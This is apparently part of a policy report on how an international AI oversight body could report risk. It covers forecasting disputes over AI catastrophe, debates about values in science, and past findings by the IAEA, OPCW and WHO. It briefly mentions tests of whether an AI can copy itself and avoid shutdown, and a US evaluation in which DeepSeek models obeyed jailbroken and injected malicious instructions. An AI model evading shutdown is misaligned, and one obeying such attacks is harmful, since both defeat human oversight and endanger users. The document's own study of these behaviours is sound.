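In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran an eight-week debate between 22 people who disagreed about AI. Half were "concerned" specialists and half were "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the exercise in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They asked each person how likely it was that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A future in which people survived but AI systems made every important decision did not count.

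The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The debate caused little of even that small movement. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result either.

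The median sceptic and the median concerned participant gave similar chances, 90 and 88 per cent, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100. However, the sceptics expected AI to take much longer to go far beyond human abilities. The two groups also disagreed about whether AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. Chip logs and test scores provide little evidence on these last three questions.

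The participants were few, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so their forecasts don't show what experts in general believe. The study is better evidence that long, well-informed argument may not close such a gap. The organisers also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave such demonstrations more weight than theory, which is a point in favour of sharing test results. But the organisers calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

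Governments might instead trust whoever has predicted AI best so far. The Forecasting Research Institute had run a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with events. By 2025 an AI system had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and domain experts 8.6 per cent. Participants generally underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so more. But participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers, which also covered energy and weapons, had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. A good record therefore doesn't yet show whose estimate of the risk of catastrophe to believe.

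Later surveys support the same conclusion, although they ask different questions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to forecast American growth, first with no assumption about AI progress and then assuming rapid progress. Nearly 80 per cent of the variation in the forecasts for 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI progress. Disagreement between economists about growth at a given pace accounted for 16.1 per cent, and disagreement about the pace itself for 0.3 per cent. Some of the 16.1 per cent may be hidden disagreement about capabilities, since two economists could read the same description of rapid progress and imagine different systems. Growth is also easier to forecast than catastrophe, which has no past record.

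Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two clusters, seeing AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, so better information might change some minds. But people who are already worried may read more about the subject, and the sceptics in the 2023 debate stayed sceptical after a median of 80 hours' work. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have held both views.

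Capabilities still matter to the forecasts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, found that the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and 10 per cent if it was rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments into acting before so many people died.

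All of these are disputes about facts, even if nobody can yet settle them. Deciding what to do about a given probability requires value judgements. One participant on the sceptical side of the 2023 debate thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity was 1 per cent or 25 per cent, because both were far too high. People who disagree widely about the probability can therefore want the same policy, and people who agree on it can want different ones. A secretariat that put the risk at 5 per cent would be making an estimate, but if it called the risk "low", it would also be telling governments how much risk to tolerate.

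### Deciding that the evidence is enough

A secretariat could avoid words like "low" and still, according to a well-known argument in the philosophy of science, make value judgements. Richard Rudner set it out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). The argument goes like this:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely.
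3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Judging how bad a mistake would be is a value judgement, so scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of machine-made belt buckles that might be defective. Anyone would demand much stronger evidence that the drug was safe than that the buckles were sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk. An AI body might claim, for example, that a model cannot help an unskilled attacker shut down a power grid. Whether twenty or two thousand failed attempts are enough to support that claim depends partly on how much harm a blackout would do.

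Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the argument to choices that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. Its main example was research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Researchers had to choose a level of statistical significance, which trades false alarms against missed effects. Pathologists had to decide whether ambiguous slides of rat liver showed tumours, and different experts counted different numbers on the same slides. Regulators then had to decide whether to assume that a safe dose existed. Someone who marks an AI model's ambiguous answer as dangerous or harmless makes much the same kind of judgement as the pathologists, as does a company deciding whether an odd event counts as an incident.

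Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that scientists can rely on values without being free to conclude whatever they want. The book distinguishes two roles for values. In an indirect role, they help a scientist decide how much evidence to require. In a direct role, they serve as a reason to accept the claim itself, which Douglas considers illegitimate when a scientist is deciding what to conclude from the evidence. A secretariat would be using values indirectly if it required strong evidence before accusing a company, because false accusations do damage. It would be using them directly, in place of evidence, if it called a training run harmless to avoid offending the company's home state.

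The harm of missing a real danger can also count in favour of raising an alarm. The paper *Big bang, low bar* criticises an editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed warnings of AI catastrophe as fearmongering. The paper argues that the bar for taking such warnings seriously is rightly low, and that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss them with such certainty. Taking a warning seriously requires less evidence than believing it. Even so, a body that investigated every alarming claim would overstretch its staff and lose credibility.

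### Reporting the probability and leaving the decision to others

Richard Jeffrey's reply to Rudner, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), denies the first step of Rudner's argument, that scientists must accept or reject hypotheses. Jeffrey thought they could instead state how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. The same finding may also be useful for many decisions with different stakes. A batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus might be good enough for animals but not for children, so the scientist has no single set of consequences to weigh.

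Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who says a hypothesis has a probability of 80 per cent is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is 80 per cent, and must decide whether there is enough evidence for it. Jeffrey answered that stating a probability expresses a degree of confidence and does not mean accepting a further hypothesis. That may be right for one person's beliefs. But Rudner's point has more force for a secretariat's official figure, because staff choose the data and method, decide to publish the result, and governments will act on it.

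Gregor Betz argues in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) that scientists can avoid value judgements by weakening a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. They can give a range instead of a single number, say only that an outcome is possible, or state what would follow if a certain assumption were true. The remaining chance of error would then be no greater than in the everyday claims that people rely on without weighing the consequences of being wrong. On this view, a secretariat could say almost anything about AI risk if it hedged enough. But a claim weak enough to be beyond doubt may be too weak to help a minister.

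### Two triggers for the same training runs

A hypothetical example shows how much of the judgement a secretariat can leave to governments. Suppose it monitors 400 training runs a year, 8 of which break an agreed limit. It has to choose a rule for deciding which runs to flag as possible breaches.

| | Sensitive trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches caught | 7 | 4 |
| Breaches missed | 1 | 4 |
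| Permitted runs wrongly flagged | 39 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are real breaches | 7 of 46, about 15 per cent | 4 of 8, or 50 per cent |

The strict trigger looks more reliable because half its flags are real, but it misses half the breaches. The sensitive trigger catches three more breaches and wrongly flags 35 more runs. It is the better choice only if missing a breach is at least 35 ÷ 3, or about 12, times as bad as a false accusation. The logs of the 400 runs don't show whether it is. A secretariat that picks either trigger and publishes only the flags has therefore made that value judgement for everyone, even if its staff never considered the ratio.

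Jeffrey's advice would be to publish probabilities and not flags. If every run that sets off the strict trigger also sets off the sensitive one, the runs fall into three groups:

| Group | Runs | Breaches among them | Chance that a run is a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets off both triggers | 8 | 4 | 50 per cent |
| Sets off only the sensitive trigger | 38 | 3 | About 8 per cent |
| Sets off neither | 354 | 1 | About 0.3 per cent |

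Each government can now set its own threshold. If a government thinks a missed breach is 20 times as bad as a false accusation, it should look into any run with a probability above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent, which means 46 runs. One that thinks a missed breach is only five times as bad should look into only those above 1 in 6, or about 17 per cent, which means 8 runs. They can use the same report without first agreeing on how much a false accusation matters, and the secretariat doesn't have to decide for them.

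The percentages still depend on how common breaches are, and a real secretariat would not know that 8 runs in 400 broke the limit. If the sensitive trigger kept the same rates of success and error but only 2 runs were breaches, about 4 per cent of its flags would be real breaches. With 20 breaches, the share would be about 32 per cent. To publish a single figure, the secretariat would have to assume a number of breaches, as Rudner's objection predicts. It could instead follow Betz and publish the range from 4 to 32 per cent with the assumptions behind it. A government could still use that range to rank runs for inspection, though it would find it harder to justify a public accusation. The secretariat could also narrow the range by inspecting a few runs at random, including some that set off neither trigger. If it inspected only flagged runs, it would not learn how many breaches it missed.

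### When nobody can check the probabilities

Probabilities are well suited to breaches of a numerical limit, because inspections can show whether the estimates were right. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, explain why the same approach is much harder for catastrophic AI risks. They use "risk model" to mean a set of linked estimates of how a hazard leads to harm. Insurers can check a flood risk model against flood records, but there are no such records for catastrophes that have not happened, and AI risk models are meant to help prevent the events that would test them.

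The structure of a risk model can change its result more than any of its data. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps and an AI system gives the attacker a 30 per cent chance of success at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If one skill decides every step, so that they all succeed or fail together, the chance is 30 per cent. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, although the assumption is rarely justified. For example, a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten parameters has 45, so adding parameters can mean more guessing about these relationships.

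Analysts also have to choose which scenarios to include, and a total based on a few scenarios leaves out the harm from all the others. The workshop's participants suggested that many current methods therefore give something like a lower bound on the risk. That may be good enough for deciding which safeguard to strengthen first, but Jackson and colleagues think that deciding whether a model is safe to release may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds. Whether the evidence is good enough thus depends on how it is used. This is close to Rudner's point, though Jackson and colleagues reached it from the practical problems of building risk models.

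The usual way to fill the gaps is to ask experts, but the answer depends on which experts are asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The 1,321 who answered that question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. A secretariat that wanted to pass on "the expert estimate" would have to choose between the two. When a Harvard event's organisers asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the median answer was in the range from 40 to 60 per cent. Much of that difference probably comes from who chose to attend, though the organisers had also changed the wording slightly.

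A secretariat could always publish the full range of estimates. In the 2023 debate, informed people put the chance of catastrophe at anywhere from about 0.1 to 20 per cent. Reporting that range would be accurate and contain no verdict, but governments could use it to justify almost any policy. They would learn more from the reasons the estimates differ, such as disagreement over whether society would respond in time. Jackson and colleagues similarly favour running several risk models side by side, because the differences between them show which assumptions matter most. Models that give different estimates of the total harm may also point to the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most.

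### Some judgements are larger than others

Reporting can still be more or less biased. Some of an AI body's choices can change its message more than others, and the governments receiving the message can undo only some of them.

The choice of threshold can have a large effect, as the two triggers show, but governments can apply a different threshold if they also receive the probability for each run. The test-ban organisation works in roughly this way, since any member that dislikes its screening rule can apply a different one to the recordings.

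Choices about what to collect are harder to undo. If the body gathered records only for training runs above 10²⁶ operations, no later analysis of those records could reveal a dangerous model trained with less. The body's members would have to make this choice for the secretariat, probably while negotiating over cost and commercial secrecy, and it might seem purely technical at the time. If the body published the threshold, governments would at least know which training runs its records left out.

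Undisclosed omissions do the most damage to neutrality because readers can't notice them. Anthropic's "less than a factor of two" was an example. A secretariat could similarly publish a correct probability without saying how few cases it was based on.

Some judgements depend very little on values. An estimate that chips reach between 30 and 50 per cent of their full speed is a technical one that engineers can test. The consequences of being wrong matter a little even there, for instance in deciding how wide to make the range. They matter much more in a statement that a model is safe enough to release, because whoever makes it has to decide how much harm other people should accept. An AI body that published its inputs, its method and a range for each run would still be making value judgements, but governments could find most of them and replace them with their own if they had people able to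 redo the analysis.

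## What happens to international agencies that do issue findings?

Governments that cannot redo a secretariat's analysis will ask the secretariat what its figures mean. Journalists will too, as they did with the head of the test-ban organisation in February 2026, although his mandate did not require him to interpret the data for them. Three other agencies, which cover nuclear material, chemical weapons and epidemics, have authority to answer such questions. Each has lost access, money or support after issuing findings, but several of their most disputed findings have held up.

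### Why secretariats come under pressure to speak

An international agency's findings are valuable in a dispute because the agency belongs to neither side. IAEA head Rafael Grossi told reporters in June 2026 that people tend to trust the IAEA more than national governments, according to Yonhap's *IAEA chief highlights verification role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal* (2026).

Governments in a dispute often quote an agency selectively. On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran to let inspectors return to its bombed nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they cited Grossi's view that no technical reason prevented it. Iranian officials have preferred to quote a remark Grossi made in June 2025, while Israel was bombing their country, that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a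 nuclear weapon. Both quotations are accurate, but each leaves out what the other side considers essential.

Declining to comment doesn't solve this, because the accused state can announce that the agency found nothing, and the accuser can say that the agency missed the violation.

Governments also act when an agency has issued no finding. On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in an attack on Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on these weapons, could at that time determine whether a chemical attack had occurred but not who was responsible, according to Middle East Online's *OPCW says Syrian forces perpetrated 2017 chemical attack*. The United States, Britain and France, which had their own intelligence and interests, blamed the Syrian government and bombed its facilities on 14 April, a week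 before OPCW inspectors first reached the site.

### How the IAEA reaches a conclusion

The IAEA checks that states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how IAEA staff compare what a state declares, what inspectors collect, and all other information, including news reports and what states volunteer about one another. The staff use this comparison to draw a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

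Some of the agency's work is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships out 290. It should hold 210 kilograms, but a physical count finds 206. The gap of 4 kilograms is half of the 8 that the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. If the typical measurement error for the whole balance is 3 kilograms, that error could easily explain the gap. If it is 1 kilogram, measurement error is a very unlikely explanation, and the inspectors need to look for another.

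The International Atomic Energy Agency can only account for nuclear material it knows about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors had regularly accounted for the material Iraq declared, and many governments took this as evidence that Iraq had no weapons programme. After the war, inspectors found a large secret one. States responded in 1997 with an additional agreement that gives the agency more access and information. Where a state has accepted it, agency staff may eventually conclude that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Elsewhere, they usually reach that conclusion only for declared material.

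At the International Atomic Energy Agency, governments make the final decision on violations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) explains that inspectors' findings go to a board of 35 governments, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council. Thirteen of the seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. A compliance finding therefore needs both technical evidence and the support of a majority of the board, and critics can attack either.

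### Iraq and Iran

In late 2002 the United States and Britain accused Iraq of reviving its nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors returned that November with wide powers. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revival. He also reported that documents supposedly showing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began on 20 March.

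The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion concluded in 2004 that the country had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. This is unusually good evidence that the agency was right, because it came from the side that had rejected the agency's finding. But the finding had not prevented the war, and in 2005 the US government tried to deny ElBaradei a third term, though it eventually gave way.

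The agency's finding on Iran, published in November 2011 as an annex to its regular report, relied far more on information from governments. One member state had supplied more than a thousand pages of documents, and more than ten others had supplied further information. The staff compared this material with the results of their own inspections and interviews and judged it credible overall. They concluded that Iran had carried out activities relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device, mostly before the end of 2003.

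Iran called the annex politically motivated and the documents forgeries. It could also point to a leaked American cable from 2009 that described Yukiya Amano, who headed the agency by 2011, as "solidly in the U.S. court". The board still voted 32 to 2 to express its concern, and Western governments tightened sanctions over the following months.

In its final assessment in 2015, the agency maintained that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, but concluded that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some relevant skills. It found no credible sign of the work after 2009. Documents that Israel took from a Tehran archive in 2018 also described an organised programme, but Israel is not a neutral source. The 2011 finding therefore has weaker independent support than the one on Iraq. An AI body that followed up tips from intelligence services would have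 the same difficulty, because the governments best able to uncover a hidden training run would often be rivals of the country hosting it.

In its next major finding, on 31 May 2025, the agency reported that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in a structured programme until the early 2000s, and that it had no credible indications of such a programme continuing. On 12 June the board voted by 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was breaching its obligations, its first such finding against Iran in almost twenty years. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. Iran accused the agency of supplying a pretext. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations the previous November, so the vote probably did not cause the attack, but it made the attack easier to justify.

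Iran had responded to the vote by announcing a new enrichment plant. Inspectors had to cancel a visit to it planned for the day the strikes began, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). If Iran was still expecting inspectors the day after the finding, the bombing probably did more than the vote to end inspections. But Iran had retaliated against the board before. It stopped applying the additional agreement after the board referred it to the Security Council in 2006, and removed 27 of the agency's cameras after a critical resolution in 2022.

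The agency has lost access to a lot of information as a result. In November 2026 it still did not know exactly where the new plant was. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which Grossi has estimated could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but they have been unable to do so since June 2025. They have returned only to the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes did not damage.

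Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of further American attacks. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the lost inspections reverses cause and effect. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi had told the Security Council in October that access was Iran's legal obligation. Both arguments can be right, since a state can have a duty to admit inspectors and still have reason to fear how others will use the information.

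Iran raised that fear. It wrote to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep its own information confidential, Associated Press reports. An AI body with a register of large data centres would have to protect it just as carefully, because attackers could use it to choose targets. That danger would exist even if the secretariat never gave an opinion on what happened at those sites.

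### Naming the perpetrators of chemical attacks

From 2015 the OPCW and the UN ran a joint team that identified who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team held the Syrian government responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council. Britain and 30 other countries proposed giving the job to the OPCW's secretariat instead. In June 2018 OPCW member states approved the proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

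The proposal passed under the chemical weapons treaty's voting rule, which requires two thirds of the votes cast for and against and doesn't count abstentions. The 82 states in favour were only about 42 per cent of the OPCW's 193 members. The proposal would have failed under the test-ban treaty's rule for inspections, which treats an abstention like a vote against, if that rule had applied to the whole membership.

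In *On the Results of the Vote on the British Draft Decision*, Kalamanov (2018), speaking for Russia, objected to the "politicisation" of the OPCW. That November, Russia and Iran tried to withhold funding by forcing the first budget vote in the OPCW's history, which they lost by 99 to 27, according to Gulf Times' *chemical arms body wins more funding*.

The OPCW decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) directs the secretariat to identify the perpetrators in cases in Syria where its fact-finding mission has established that chemical weapons were used or likely used. The secretariat created an Investigation and Identification Team for this. Like other international inquiries, the team establishes facts on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that criminal courts require. The team is not a court and cannot make a final finding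 that a state broke the treaty, so member states decide what follows.

In January 2026 the team published its fifth report, on a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016. Its staff reviewed more than 15,600 files, assessed 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples, and considered whether someone had staged the attack. They concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder, injuring 35 people whom they identified by name. OPCW (2026) notes that this was the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the team's investigations, because President Bashar al-Assad had fled the country in December 2024. The team has not always blamed his government. In its fourth report, it blamed the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack at Marea in 2015.

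Douma was the most disputed case. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that attackers had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. Two months later an internal engineering assessment leaked, in which the inspector Ian Henderson found it more probable that someone had placed two gas cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. This supported the Russian and Syrian claim that rebels had staged the attack. In January 2020 Russia convened an informal meeting of Security Council members, where Henderson described serious misgivings within the team about whether a chemical attack had occurred. According to the summary the United Nations (2020) circulated, he rejected the label "whistleblower" and wanted science and engineering to resolve the matter.

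The OPCW commissioned an outside inquiry into the leaks. It found that Henderson did not have access to all the documents, interviews and laboratory results, and that a second dissenting inspector never went to the site in Douma and left before most of the work was done (Arab News, *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry*). OPCW head Fernando Arias said the two "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence" (Daily Herald, 2020). Independent experts and journalists, including the investigative site Bellingcat, reviewed the leaked documents and concluded that they did not undermine the official report (Arms Control Today, *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings*).

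But OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) was about confidentiality, and it could not settle the engineering question for people who already distrusted the organisation. The identification team took up that question later, and its task included assessing the claims of staging, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Confirms More Syrian Chemical Weapons Use*. In January 2023 OPCW (2023) concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people. The Syrian foreign ministry "totally" rejected the report, according to DW. The answer came more than three years after the leak, and from the same secretariat. Under the test-ban treaty, inspectors could attach their disagreements to their report. If the OPCW had published Henderson's objections with a technical reply in 2019, Russia would have had less to reveal.

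In 2021, member states acted on the findings by voting 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights, the Oman Observer reported. It was the first time the OPCW had imposed that penalty on a member, according to Newsday (2026).

Assad's fall then made it possible to check another disputed conclusion. Since 2014 the secretariat had maintained that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions at several undeclared locations, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that they included rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta. Syria's new leaders have an interest in exposing Assad's crimes, but the discovery would be hard to dismiss because inspectors found the weapons and laboratories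 can test their contents. It does not show who dropped the cylinders at Douma.

Russia's delegate still accused the OPCW of rushing to assign blame and told the Council that the organisation had "long ago compromised itself", according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Other governments rewarded Syria's new openness in July, when the OPCW's council restored the country's rights by consensus on a draft with 67 sponsors, according to Abdulghany (2026), in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that by September the OPCW had confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014. But Syria's own ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that a completely accurate declaration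 will ever be possible, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026).

### The World Health Organization and the week in January 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO) has to judge an outbreak before anyone knows how it will end. Under a treaty called the International Health Regulations, its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through international spread and may require a coordinated response. A committee of outside experts advises the director-general. A declaration brings recommendations, for example on travel, but no penalties.

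The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to discuss a new coronavirus in China. Its members were divided, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency. The WHO then knew of fewer than 600 confirmed cases, nearly all of them in China. After travelling to Beijing, Tedros declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were close to 8,000 confirmed cases.

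An independent panel requested by member states concluded in 2021 that the COVID-19 outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January 2020. It blamed much of the delay on the regulations, which make the WHO cautious and dependent on the affected state. Politics may have contributed too. In leaked recordings of internal meetings, WHO officials complained that China was withholding data, while the organisation was praising China in public. An agency that needs a government's continued cooperation has a reason to avoid criticising it, but outsiders can't easily tell how much that influenced the WHO's decision.

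The eight-day delay probably did less harm than governments' inaction afterward. The panel described February 2020 as a lost month because many governments waited to see what would happen even after the WHO had raised the alarm. A finding gives governments a reason to act, but they can still choose not to.

The United States and China, the two most powerful states involved, then turned against the WHO. President Trump accused it of favouring China, suspended American funding in 2020 and began withdrawing the country from the organisation. His successor reversed this, but Trump restarted the withdrawal in 2025 and the United States left in January 2026. China denied the WHO further access by rejecting its 2021 plan for a second study of the virus's origins, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

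Critics have accused the WHO both of exaggerating threats and of acting too slowly. In 2009 it declared a flu pandemic that turned out to be mild. In 2014 it did not declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa until August, more than four months after Guinea had confirmed its outbreak. An AI body that had to announce when a model had become dangerous would risk both criticisms, and would probably also have to decide before the evidence was complete.

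Governments have since changed the rules, but cautiously. Amendments to the regulations, in force since September 2025 for the states that accepted them, add a "pandemic emergency" as a second, higher level of alert. Negotiators discussed adding an earlier, lower-level alert but dropped it, although the main complaint about January 2020 was that the warning came late. The separate pandemic agreement that WHO members adopted in May 2025 explicitly gives the secretariat no power to dictate national laws or policies. The United States rejected the amendments and took no part in the final talks on the agreement.

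### An American assessment of Chinese AI models

No international agency has yet made a contested finding about an AI model. The closest case comes from the United States, itself a competitor in AI. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. In its AI Action Plan that July, the government had asked CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions.

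CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and political content. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. AI agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. In the announcement, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

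Many readers treated the document as advocacy. Eric Hartford, who develops openly available models, accused the government of turning open science into a security scare. The complaint was partly about fairness, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights (the adjustable numbers that make them work), and anyone can run them without the filters that a company adds to its own service. In a January 2025 test by the American technology company Cisco, DeepSeek's R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts, and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B blocked only 4 per cent. OpenAI's closed o1-preview blocked 74 per cent. Some of the weakness that CAISI found may therefore come from differences in how companies train and release models, and have little to do with China. CAISI partly answered this objection by including an open American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

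Who ran the evaluation matters more for some of its results than for others. Anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat the security tests, so a sceptical government can check CAISI's 94 per cent figure for itself. The comparison of political narratives depends on which statements American officials chose to test and which they considered misleading. An international body could have run the same security tests and probably obtained similar figures, and no cabinet minister would have announced a winner. But it would have had much more trouble agreeing on a list of false narratives.

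Italy, Australia and Taiwan had restricted DeepSeek without waiting for an international assessment, and months before the US government's CAISI published anything.

### Whether data-only arrangements fared better

States interfered with the OPCW long before it could assign blame for chemical attacks. In April 2002 member states removed its first director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. The United States had led the campaign and accused him of mismanagement. Bustani believed that Washington feared his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which could have sent inspectors there before the war. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. In April 2018, two months before the OPCW gained the power to name perpetrators, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack its network from a car parked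 near its headquarters. It was then analysing the nerve agent from an attack in Salisbury, England, and investigating a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, so its laboratory results alone were enough to make it a target.

Politics has also affected data exchange without an international secretariat. The United States and Russia inspected each other, exchanged data and drew their own conclusions under New START, a treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States accused Russia of non-compliance in January 2023, and that Russia suspended its participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. The Biological Weapons Convention has neither inspections nor an agency to issue findings, so it could hardly provoke this kind of dispute, but it also failed to detect the Soviet Union's large secret weapons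 programme, which defectors exposed.

The test-ban organisation drew criticism for its two statements about China in 2026, but it has lost far less than the IAEA has in Iran. Its restraint probably helps, and so does its ability to collect data from outside a country. A seismic station in Kazakhstan can record an event in China without China's permission, whereas a nuclear inspector needs a visa. An AI body would be closer to the IAEA in this respect, because companies or governments could withhold chip logs and test results whether it assessed the data or only passed them on.

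Data-only bodies have had less influence than those that issue findings when states disagreed about the evidence. The IAEA's referral of Iran in 2006 led to UN sanctions, then to negotiations and the 2015 agreement, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections. That agreement weakened after the United States withdrew in 2018, while the agency was still reporting that Iran complied. By contrast, the test-ban organisation's recordings did little to settle the dispute over Lop Nur. They have mattered most after North Korean tests, when few governments doubted what had happened.

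The IAEA draws conclusions about more than 180 states each year, and hardly anyone objects to most of them, so the famous disputes make findings look more dangerous than they usually are. Disputes tend to arise when a finding threatens a government that has a powerful ally or something to hide.

None of these agencies has had to make and enforce a compliance finding against a great power. When the United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, Wasil notes, the OPCW had not officially investigated the alleged violations. The OPCW has since confirmed a riot-control agent in samples from the Ukrainian front, but it has not identified who used it. The identification team's mandate covers only Syria, though the 2018 decision lets any other member ask for experts to help identify those responsible for an attack on its territory. The WHO did have to judge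 an outbreak in China, and it hesitated. Most of the companies whose models an AI body would assess are in the United States and China, and both governments could withhold data and funding and veto any Security Council action.

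## Who gains when data are shared but the capacity to analyse them is not?

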